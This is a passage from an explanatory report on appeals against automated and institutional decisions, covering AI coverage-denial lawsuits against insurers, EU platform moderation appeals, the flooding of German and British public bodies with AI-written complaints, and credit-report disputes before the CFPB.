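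On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. In the case against Humana, JD Supra reports, the plaintiffs argue that the insurer relies on a flawed model because it knows that so few policyholders will appeal. KFF's appeal rate of 11.5% is much higher, but it covers refused requests of all kinds, while the complaints concern care after a hospital stay.

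None of the three cases has reached trial. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge has allowed claims that the company broke contracts promising that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson described the software as a guide to the care a patient may need. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that dispute for later. It requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. Under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask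 permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial about a year later.

In August 2025, a judge of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let the main claims against Humana continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Humana replied in the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that physicians make every such refusal individually. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request a class action and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

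The case against Cigna concerns a different program, PxDx, which allegedly let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one per second. In *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, Cigna told Bloomberg Government that the program does not use AI and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In August 2026 both sides asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

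### Platform decisions in the European Union

The largest appeal figures come from social media and other online platforms. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission also reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in early 2025, but this figure covers far fewer disputes.

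These totals show that the right to appeal has practical value. Millions of people got a post or account back, and most of them would never have gone to court. The totals also show that platforms make a very large number of first decisions that they won't defend on appeal.

The 30% overturn rate covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. heise online's *50 million times right* puts the number of decisions in the EU's public database at more than 3.6 billion. If that total covered the same platforms and dates as the appeals data, users would have appealed about 4.6% of decisions, and platforms would have reversed about 1.4%. These figures are rough because the two datasets probably match only loosely, and the 1.4% leaves out any mistakes that nobody appealed.

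A reviewer may restore a post because the software misread it, because the user added context, or because the case was doubtful and restoring it was easier. A reversal therefore does not always mean the software made a mistake. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the decisions enforced a platform's own terms and conditions, so in an internal review the platform decides what its rule means and whether it made a mistake. It could raise its overturn rate by granting appeals generously, or lower it by rejecting them all.

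An average also reveals little about a single platform. According to a Commission document published by the Danish parliament, the Folketing, users challenged more than 16 million removals on Meta and TikTok alone in the second half of 2024, and the platforms overturned almost 35% of them. Even this narrower figure excludes harmful posts that stayed up.

### Who stays silent

Some people don't know there is a decision to appeal. In a judgment on Justia, a Michigan man, Lucente, knew that the state was taking money from his wages and accepted that he had to repay benefits, but did not know that the sum included fraud penalties. When he found out and appealed in January 2016, the agency told him he was too late. In a 2022 Michigan Court of Appeals case, a woman testified that the fraud notices had never reached her and that she learned of them when she called the agency two years later. The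 agency refused to reopen her case because the deadline had passed.

Others receive a letter that doesn't explain the accusation. Northern Express describes a Michigan claimant named Martin, who fought a fraud finding for 18 months and learned the details only at the end. Her employer paid her every two weeks. She had reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer had reported the actual pay for each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. If she had been told this at the start, she could have answered the accusation in a few sentences. Many people in her place would have given up before finding out.

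These two failures affect the overturn rate differently. A lost letter stops people with good and bad cases alike, so it can reduce the number of appeals without changing the overturn rate. A poor explanation is more likely to stop people with good cases, because they can't tell that their case is good, so it can lower the overturn rate.

Low stakes deter people from appealing even when they know the decision was wrong. A user who loses one comment may not think getting it back is worth ten minutes. If software wrongly deletes a million comments, the total harm is considerable, but no single user has much reason to appeal.

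An appeal can cost too much for someone with little money, even when the stakes are high. She may have to take unpaid time off work, find old records or pay a lawyer, and she may need the disputed money for rent before anyone decides her case. If the decision letter is in a language she reads poorly, she also has to find a translator before the deadline. A person who depends on an agency for next month's payment may also fear that a complaint will draw attention to the rest of her file. A detained immigrant who appeals a deportation order will often stay in detention until the appeal is over, so giving up can be the quickest way to be released.

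In American immigration courts, the people treated worst tend to be the least able to appeal. Judges differ greatly in how often they order deportation, and an appeals board is supposed to make the results more consistent. In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, David Hausman (2016) found that the board did not even out the differences. The harsher judges tended to order people deported early, before they had found a lawyer or applied for protection, and people in that position rarely appealed.

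Two hypothetical judges each hear 100 similar cases. The first orders 80 deportations and the second orders 50. The 30 extra people the first judge orders deported have no lawyers and don't appeal. Ten people appeal each judge's decisions, and two of each ten win, so the totals fall to 78 and 48. Both judges have an overturn rate of 20%, but the gap between them is still 30 deportations. An official who looked only at the appeals would think the judges were equally good.

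In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, expects people with more money and education to appeal more often, so that individual appeals shift the remaining mistakes onto people who are already disadvantaged. His example is the software that estimated exam grades during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the software favoured wealthy schools, their students would keep the grades that were too high and also be better at challenging the ones they disliked.

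Huq adds that appeals could increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students get a grade that is too low. Wealthy parents file 100 appeals, and the reviewers correct ten of the bad grades but also raise 15 that were already right, which leaves 55 wrong grades. He also cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human judgement to a simple statistical tool tends to make it less accurate.

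That research is a weaker objection to appeals than it may seem, because it mainly concerns how well people and formulas judge the same sort of case, and an appellant can bring facts the software never had. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the interim report came after reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. The risk Huq describes is greater when the reviewer has only a persuasive letter and no new evidence, as in many appeals over exam grades.

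Huq's point about unequal use is harder to answer, although his essay infers it from people's circumstances and doesn't measure who appealed. Hausman's findings support it, since access to a lawyer affected whether people could use their right to appeal. But unequal use doesn't imply that people who can appeal should lose the chance. Huq wants a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to examine the whole system. An organisation can use an audit to look for mistakes among people who never appealed, and still let someone with evidence such as a payslip appeal.

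### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

A random audit selects cases by lottery from all the decisions, or from those that nobody appealed. Reviewers then decide each selected case again, preferably without seeing the original result, and ask the person affected for any evidence missing from the file. Because every case had a known chance of selection, the share of mistakes in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole group.

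In the insurer example, nobody appealed 98,750 of the refusals. If auditors checked 1,000 of these at random, they would find on average about 12 mistakes if the insurer's overall error rate was 2%, 93 if it was 10% and 397 if it was 40%. Auditors could therefore use the sample to distinguish these three error rates, which they could not do from the appeal records. If they found 93 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7.5% to 11.1% of unappealed refusals. Adding the 800 mistakes found on appeal gives an error rate of roughly 8% to 12% for all 100,000 refusals.

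At 20 minutes per case, the audit would take 333 hours, compared with 417 hours for the 1,250 appeals. It is a poor way to find individual mistakes, because most of the sampled refusals are correct, but it measures how many mistakes the appeals miss. The insurer could also draw larger samples from groups that seldom appeal, such as customers who need a translator, to check whether they are wrongly refused more often.

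American unemployment insurance already works partly this way. Under the Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, states draw random samples of benefit payments and denials, and investigators recheck them with claimants and employers. But a sample of a few hundred denials a year is too small to find a software fault that affects only 50 people. A sample of 1,000 can also miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the auditors have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes.

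The audit's result also depends on the auditors, who need the same evidence and the same freedom to question the software's method as any other reviewer. People who ignored the first letter may ignore the auditors' letter too, so the auditors need to phone them or get the records from someone else. Counting cases with no reply as correct would bring back the problem the audit was meant to solve.

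## How do appeals get flooded, and is AI doing it?

Most people who could appeal don't, partly because writing an appeal takes work. A chatbot can now do that work in minutes, but reviewers still have to read the result. The system is flooded when appeals are too numerous, or too long and complex, for reviewers to keep up.

### Different floods need different responses

In the insurer example, 9,200 people never challenged a refusal that was wrong. If chatbots help 800 of them write a letter, the reviewers have more to do, but they spend the extra time correcting the insurer's mistakes. The insurer should hire more reviewers or make better first decisions.

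Other people appeal with weak cases, often in good faith, because appealing now takes little effort. Clear reasons for the refusal will put some of them off, and reviewers can settle many of the remaining cases after a short first look.

Some appeals come through intermediaries, which are firms or groups that file appeals for others, often in bulk and for payment. If a firm keeps 25% of a $400 refund and spends $2 on filing, it can expect to profit from any claim with more than a 2% chance of success. Its customers lose nothing when a claim fails, so neither they nor the firm have much reason to drop weak claims. Claims firms were using templates to file flight-delay claims long before chatbots, and similar businesses have contributed to the surge in American credit complaints. Governments can respond by changing what these firms earn. In the Netherlands, where people can object to the official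 valuation of their property, a reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, 2026).

People who run a hostile campaign may not care whether their appeals succeed, because they aim to use up reviewers' time. Organised groups have already sent public bodies large numbers of freedom-of-information requests and challenges to voter registrations. Better explanations won't deter these groups, and they can use up the time of any extra reviewers too. Identity checks and limits per person suit this problem better.

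The insurer's figures show how differently these floods can look. It normally receives 800 good appeals and 450 weak ones, and each takes 20 minutes:

| What changes | Appeals | Overturn rate | Hours of review | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1,250 | 64% | 417 | 800 |
| 800 more people with good cases appeal | 2,050 | 78% | 683 | 1,600 |
| Ten times as many people with weak cases appeal | 5,300 | 15% | 1,767 | 800 |
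| The same appeals take three times as long to read | 1,250 | 64% | 1,250 | 800 |

A manager who only counts appeals would miss the flood in the last row. Limiting the number of appeals per person wouldn't help either, but limiting their length might.

### A search across 12 countries

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts, in each of 12 countries. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be flooded. Further model calls gathered and checked the evidence on most of these, and one researcher decided which cases to keep. A case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or another reputable source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

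The search yielded 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials had attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and in the other 26 only outside sources, such as news outlets, had done so. Courts and legal services had the most cases, with 19, followed by complaints to regulators with ten and benefits with nine. Many of the 84 are not appeals, because the search also covered things like freedom-of-information requests and public comments on planning.

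The researchers found more requests in 50 cases (60%) and longer or more complex requests in 76 (90%). Forty-two cases had both, so only eight had more requests without an increase in length or complexity.

In 87% of cases, language models helped people write legally sophisticated text cheaply. People almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no evidence yet of AI agents navigating government websites and filing requests on their own.

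Such agents may simply be hard to spot. Officials can recognise a 40-page letter full of invented court rulings, but an agent that fills in a short online form leaves the same record as a person. Officials would notice only that more forms were arriving, which could have many causes.

The study can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. The search collected only positive cases, and only 25 of them have figures over time. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. No second researcher coded the cases independently. But the researchers rejected most candidate cases because nobody had publicly attributed a surge to AI, so they have probably missed some real ones.

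Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would require officials in many countries and services to have independently made the same mistake. But the officials may not have reached their views independently, because they read the same news about AI, and an agency that gets more complaints has an obvious reason to blame chatbots instead of its own decisions. The officials' judgement is more convincing on the length and style of the letters, which they can see, than on why more people are writing.

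The strain has been moderate so far. Governments responded in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, and in 14 they added friction, meaning they made it take more time, effort or money to get a review. The researchers expect friction to prevent a collapse because governments can add it quickly, but they warn that it deters poor and vulnerable people most. They advise governments to identify exposed services in advance, add digital identity checks to them, and find out which countermeasures are legal.

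### The German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. They mostly review decisions made by officials rather than software, but they keep detailed records of what has happened since claimants began using AI to write.

Schmitz and colleagues, citing the legal news site *Legal Tribune Online*, report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. They also mention letters of more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a judge would need more than 133 hours to read one.

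The 55% may refer only to urgent applications, in which a claimant asks for a provisional ruling because she can't wait for a full judgment. In Duisburg, urgent applications rose by 53.2% in 2025, but all new cases together rose by only 13.4%. The figures are in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's annual report to the press:

| Year | Suits | Urgent applications | All new cases |
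|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 10,146 | 861 | 11,007 |
| 2022 | 9,535 | 861 | 10,396 |
| 2023 | 9,528 | 807 | 10,335 |
| 2024 | 8,865 | 705 | 9,570 |
| 2025 | 9,770 | 1,080 | 10,850 |

Despite the sharp rise in urgent applications, the court received fewer cases in 2025 than in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Other regions had smaller increases than 55%. New cases rose by almost 20% in Hesse, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026), and by 8.2% in Saxony, according to Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*. In North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes Duisburg, suits rose by 9.3% to 66,308, still about a quarter below the 89,384 of 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

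These counts leave out the extra reading that AI-written submissions can require. The Duisburg court reports that they are often extremely long, that judges struggle to find the legal point in them, and that some rely on rulings that don't exist. The court closed 7.9% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and its backlog grew by 4.4%, but it had also just moved to a new building and changed its filing system. The average suit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before.

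The court has some grounds for suspecting AI. The jump in urgent applications came in the second half of 2025, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. But according to the same report, some of the urgent cases came from parents who went to court because a regional authority had changed its rules for approving assistants in nurseries.

Nobody has measured how many submissions involve AI. People rarely label submissions written with AI, so judges' estimates rest on experience, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). The court's judges believe that AI helps to write a considerable share of submissions in basic-income cases, especially where people have no lawyer, but plays a smaller part in pension cases. When members of the Bundestag asked about other branches of the court system, the federal government said it had no concrete findings of a current increase in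 AI-written filings.

The numbers have risen further in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites a report by campaign groups on disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income. From January to July, requests for internal review rose by 31% on the year before, suits by about 19% and urgent court applications by 125%. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-driven urgent applications could block the courts, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026). In November, the states' justice ministers called for countermeasures, possibly including a fee (taz, 2026).

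### Complaints to British public bodies

The British evidence is mainly anecdotes and estimates. In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that AI-written complaints and legal challenges were straining councils, courts, schools and MPs' offices. A caseworker for a Labour MP estimated that AI had written about half of the emails to her office, according to *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, BriefTea's digest of the report. Local government lawyers said that complaints that once ran to two pages were often ten times longer, and that some reached 200 pages.

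凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that the GMB, a union representing MPs' staff, said caseloads in some offices had at least doubled. It also reports that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. The caseworker's estimate covers one office, and the union speaks for people who want a lighter workload, so their accounts help describe the problem but can't establish its size across the country.

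The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom-of-information requests, says that AI-written requests tend to be long and repetitive, and may include irrelevant comments, mistaken demands or invented information. This makes it hard to tell what the person wants. Some letters to public bodies cite foreign rulings that don't apply in Britain. Staff can't discard such a letter, because it may still contain a genuine complaint about, say, a parking fine or an elderly parent's care.

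Some organisations now set word limits or use fixed templates. Wiltshire Council is considering AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. People working in the field expect that public bodies will need AI to sort AI-written letters, but they want humans to check the facts and make the final decision.

### Need that was there before

Appeals can also surge because people who were always entitled to a review can now ask for one. The Duisburg court acknowledges that claimants use AI to get around language barriers and a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has about 1,600 specialists in social law, compared with more than 11,300 in employment law. According to a campaigner whom Sell quotes, the state's legal advice scheme pays a lawyer €42 for advising a client and €102 for taking on a dispute with an agency. Many claimants would therefore be unable to send a letter without a chatbot's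 help.

Many complaints are justified. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed internal reviews of job-centre decisions led to a full or partial correction, as did about a third of lawsuits. Of the successful internal reviews, 51% succeeded because the agency had made a mistake or left something out. People requested about half a million of these reviews that year. A 31% rise in requests over a whole year would add 155,000 reviews, and even if only one in ten of those succeeded, 15,500 more people would get a correction.

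The campaigners' report suggests growing material hardship as one cause of the rise in urgent cases. One of the groups also says that job centres now make harsher decisions. These groups support claimants and want more funding for advice, so they have an interest in this explanation, just as overworked judges have an interest in blaming AI. Both explanations could be right, because a family that can't pay its rent has a stronger reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier to do so.

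The best test would be whether the extra appeals succeed. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved German claimants' chances. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the suits that social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. More weak cases might be coming in, but the rate had already been falling since 2022, when it was 26.34%. Because suits can take more than a year, many of the 2025 rulings probably concerned cases from before the surge. The rate also excludes 1,403 cases in which the authority gave in before a ruling.

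A long AI-written letter may hurt even a good case. The woman in the Robodebt example needed to send her payslips and point out when she had lost her job. If she had buried them in 40 pages of legal argument, a hurried reviewer might have missed them. The president of North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court has asked claimants for simple applications (n-tv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026)).

Long letters also delay other people's cases. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, notes that courts must examine AI-written submissions carefully, which can make claimants wait longer. It proposes an online service that helps people file their cases. By asking a few well-chosen questions, such a service could help people who now rely on chatbots and spare judges much of the reading.

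### What makes a process easy to flood

Free text is the most obvious weakness. Most services in the dataset accept it, often at any length, and a language model can produce as much as anyone wants. A form that asks for the disputed date, the correct amount and one supporting document leaves less room for generated text, though people with unusual cases may need space to explain them.

People file more appeals, including weak ones, when they have more to gain. Many will appeal a stopped benefit even when they are unlikely to win, but few will bother to appeal a deleted comment, however easily a chatbot could write the appeal.

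A duty to answer makes each appeal more work for reviewers. If they must respond to every point, a claimant can add 30 points in seconds and create hours of work. A platform moderator who can skim a letter is less exposed to this, but the user may not get a real review. An organisation could still require reviewers to address every relevant fact without making them rebut every invented precedent.

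The most easily overlooked weakness is that some services have had manageable numbers of appeals only because the process was too hard for most people. If difficulty kept away nine out of ten people who wanted to appeal, removing it could increase appeals tenfold. A chatbot can't add nearly as many when users can already appeal with one tap. Making a process easier can also increase numbers without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

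Schmitz and colleagues think the near-term risk of flooding is highest where the process is difficult and the reward is valuable, as in court claims and tax returns. They drew their risk factors largely from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well those factors predict flooding.

The damage also depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. A team that can decide 100 appeals a week and receives 95 has no backlog. If appeals rise by 10%, it receives 104.5 a week and will have 234 people waiting after a year.

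## What happened when credit-report disputes were flooded?

American credit bureaus faced bulk disputes long before chatbots existed. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries in their credit files. These firms benefit from a legal rule that most appeals systems lack, which requires a bureau to delete any entry it can't verify in time. A person can therefore win without anyone deciding that the entry was wrong.

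### How a dispute works

Take the man with a stranger's unpaid loan in his credit file. Software is involved in nearly every step, from the original mistake to the answer he gets:

| Step | Software or people? |
|---|---|
| The bureau adds the loan to his file | Software, which matches names, addresses and Social Security numbers |
| Another lender scores the file and refuses him credit | Software, often with no human involved |
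| The bureau turns his dispute into a code | A worker if he writes a letter; online, he picks a reason from a menu |
| The bureau sends the code to the company that supplied the entry | Software |
| That company checks its records and replies | Software or a clerk |
| The bureau keeps, changes or deletes the entry | Mostly software, following the reply |

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and 15 more if the consumer sends new evidence in that time. It must then correct or delete any entry that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the bureaus, estimated that they passed 85% of disputed items to the company that had supplied the information, rather than settling them from their own records.

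Credit bureaus send disputes to lenders through e-OSCAR, a shared electronic system that reduces most of them to one or two standard codes, such as one meaning that the account isn't the consumer's. Since 2013, the bureaus have also been able to attach the consumer's documents. But suppose a man disputes a loan that belongs to another man with the same name. If the lender checks only that the name on the loan matches the name in the file, it will confirm the entry, and the bureau will tell him that it has verified the debt.

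Few people are available to look at disputes more closely. According to ProPublica (2026), a non-profit newsroom, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or 26 seconds per item at 1,600 working hours a year, so either software handled most of the items or the workers barely read them. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

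### Why bulk disputes pay

Suppose a lender fails to answer 5% of disputes in time, regardless of their merits, and the disputed entries are then deleted. A credit repair firm disputes a late payment that really happened. If deleting the entry is worth $200 to the customer and the letter costs $2, the letter has an expected value of $10 and is worth sending. If the firm sends one every month and the 5% chance stays the same, the entry has a 46% chance of being deleted within a year.

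If an unanswered dispute left the entry in place, the firm could win only when the lender made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake were 0.5%, the letter would be worth $1, and the firm would lose money by sending it.

The flood can also create its own success. Imagine a lender whose clerks can answer 10,000 disputes within the 30 days:

| Disputes received | Unanswered at the deadline | Chance of winning by default |
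|---:|---:|---:|
| 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 12,500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 75% |

Each extra dispute letter makes the others more likely to succeed. The lender can prevent this by hiring clerks or by using software that compares a few fields and replies "verified". The software is much cheaper and protects accurate entries from deletion, but it will also confirm the stranger's loan. A deadline meant to protect people with real errors can therefore lead to worse investigations of those errors.

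Congress still had a good reason for the rule. If unanswered disputes failed, lenders would save money by ignoring them all. The law also limits the abuse a little by letting a bureau restore a deleted entry if the lender later certifies that it is accurate. But that may come too late, since a customer who needs a mortgage next month may only need the entry gone for a few weeks.

Bureaus can also end an investigation if they reasonably decide that a dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the person hasn't given enough information. They must tell the person within five business days, with the reasons and what information is missing. This power works best against a firm that sends the same uninformative letter every month.

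The exception works less well when each letter looks different. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, mentions bureau software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. A chatbot can avoid shared phrases by rewording every letter, but the software may reject an honest complaint copied from a template on a consumer website.

Bureaus also have a legal reason to ask who wrote a dispute letter. In *Warner v. Experian* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Experian didn't have to investigate a letter that a credit repair firm had written and sent without its customer's involvement. The ruling gives firms a reason to pose as their customers, which in turn gives bureaus a reason to suspect that a letter signed by a customer came from a firm.

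A false claim of identity theft can work even faster. If someone supplies an identity theft report and the other required documents, the bureau must generally block the entry within four business days. The industry calls abuse of this protection "credit washing". Clark (2025) reports in *Credit Washing Efforts Driving Credit Reporting Complaints* that the Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade group, blames credit repair firms for complaints intended to remove accurate entries.

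### How common real errors are

The best study of errors in credit files is an old one, done for a 2012 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress. In it, 1,001 people went through their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26% found at least one possible error that could matter to a lender. After disputes, the bureaus changed the reports of 21% of all participants, and 13% saw a change in their credit score. For about 5%, the change was large enough that they might have been paying too much for loans.

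These figures depend partly on the dispute system. Some of the 21% may have won by default even though the entries they disputed were accurate, while other people may have lost because a lender confirmed an incorrect entry. In a 2015 follow-up, about 70% of people with an unresolved dispute still thought the entry was wrong.

Newer figures are higher but less reliable, because they come from volunteers, who are more likely to take part if they suspect a problem. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, found that 34% of its volunteers reported at least one error in 2021 and 44% did in 2024. Many of the errors were minor, such as an old address, but 27% of the 2024 volunteers reported a serious one.

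More than 200 million Americans have credit files, so even the 5% figure would mean that more than ten million people have an error that could cost them money. Honest complaints from these people alone could overwhelm a complaints system. But errors were already common in 2012, so they can't on their own explain a sudden surge.

### Complaints doubled in a year

Someone who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The agency forwards the complaint to the company, which has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it needs longer. The agency doesn't decide who is right, so the person gets another internal review by the company, this time with a regulator watching.

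The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows how fast these complaints have grown:

| Year | Complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---:|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or other consumer reports, and 5.1 million of those were about the three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The number of people who complained is much smaller, since one submission can name up to four companies and the CFPB counts each as a separate complaint. These figures also don't show how many disputes people sent directly to the bureaus.

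The CFPB and the industry blame the volume of complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools. The agency told Congress in March 2026 that fictitious claims had overwhelmed the system, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) that the volume instead reflects deep problems in credit reporting.

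The CFPB's counts only partly support the industry. In 2025, companies returned 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and another 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together, these were about 9% of the complaints the agency forwarded. The CFPB had already set aside 7% of all complaints as not actionable, and its totals leave out about 302,200 that companies returned as duplicates.

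One bureau, which the report doesn't name, made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. The bureaus probably use different tests for fraud, since people with a credit problem often complain about all three at once and nearly all the fraudsters are unlikely to have picked the same one. We can't tell from the counts whether that bureau is rejecting honest people or the others are letting dishonest ones through. The counts also leave out any credit repair firm that successfully poses as its customer.

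Differences between states suggest that errors alone don't explain the volume of complaints. Georgia had about 29 times as many credit-reporting complaints per resident as Vermont in 2025, but only about three times as many credit-card complaints. People in Georgia may have more negative entries to dispute, but the gap is so large that local credit repair firms or advice spreading on social media probably contribute.

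Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, usually a change to the person's file, in 40% of credit-reporting complaints. That share is far too high to dismiss the complaints as noise, but some of the changes may have removed accurate entries that nobody verified in time.

AI's share of the complaints is unknown. The CFPB says the increases "coincide with" language models and AI agents, but it gives no count of AI-written complaints. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

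### When a bureau stops reading

A flood of groundless disputes can make it rational for a credit bureau to ignore genuine ones. Suppose a bureau receives 100 disputes, of which 60 are genuine. Reading one properly costs $5, and correcting a genuine error saves the bureau $20 in lawsuits and trouble with its regulator. On average, reading a dispute is worth 60% of $20, or $12, so the bureau reads them all. Now credit repair firms add 300 groundless letters that look the same until someone reads them. Only 15% of the disputes are now genuine, so reading one is worth $3, less than the $5 it costs. The bureau saves money by reading none of them, including the 60 genuine disputes it would have read before.

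The same thing can happen without a flood. If a weaker regulator means a correction saves the bureau only $8, reading one of the original 100 disputes is worth $4.80 on average, which is also less than the reading costs. The bureau can still say that bad-faith letters are the problem, because 40 of the original 100 were groundless.

In 2025, complaints doubled, and the CFPB's new leadership froze investigations and dropped cases against companies. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate started to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

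Equifax faced the same flood, but its rate did not show a similar decline. Just before the change of government in January 2025, it had agreed to pay $15 million and improve how it handles disputes, under a binding order from the CFPB. The comparison makes it hard to argue that the flood alone forced Experian and TransUnion to help fewer people, although it rests on one company and the order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the agency.

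Relief rates in earlier years also fit pressure from the regulator better than they fit complaint volume. The three bureaus together reported relief in nearly 25% of the relevant complaints in 2019 and less than 2% in 2021, according to a CFPB press release. The agency published a critical report in January 2022. That year, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, as the CFPB later noted. Relief fell, recovered and fell again while complaints kept rising.

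In 2021 the credit bureaus often gave no substantive answer to complaints they alleged a third party had sent, though consumers may authorise someone else to complain for them, according to *CFPB* (2022), a summary in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found the bureaus' methods of spotting third parties too broad, so the bureaus also dismissed legitimate concerns.

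The relief rates depend on labels that the companies themselves choose when they close complaints. In 2022 Equifax reported no relief, although its letters suggested it was helping people about as often as the other companies. A change in labeling could explain part of the recent fall in these rates. TransUnion told ProPublica it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel. Experian said it investigates all legitimate complaints but didn't answer specific questions about the decline.

 

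The number of complaints that ended in relief rose, even as the relief rates at Experian and TransUnion fell. On 24 June 2026 the CFPB said that the three bureaus had closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That was an increase of about 60%, while complaints of all kinds rose by 108%.

A careful reader could have quickly settled the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whom ProPublica interviewed. Her file listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her credit score had dropped by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt.

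In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager said she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute hadn't come from her. In January she sued all three bureaus.

Her experience fits a wider pattern of standard replies and long waits. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identified near-identical responses that the bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. In the latest months it covers, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond.

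### New hurdles for complaints

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB began showing people warnings before they could complain to it. They must first dispute the error with the credit bureau, then wait 45 days or until the dispute is no longer pending. They must also attest that they have done so and that their information is true. On one page, the CFPB tells those who complain too early that "you are impeding the system from serving other consumers" (Banking Dive, 2026).

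The 45 days match the longest investigation the law allows, according to *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The company can then take up to 60 days to answer the complaint, so a person may wait 105 days in total, during which a home buyer could lose the house.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to go to a credit bureau first. It also says the warnings appear before complaints about mortgages and other products, where they could put off people with no credit-report dispute.

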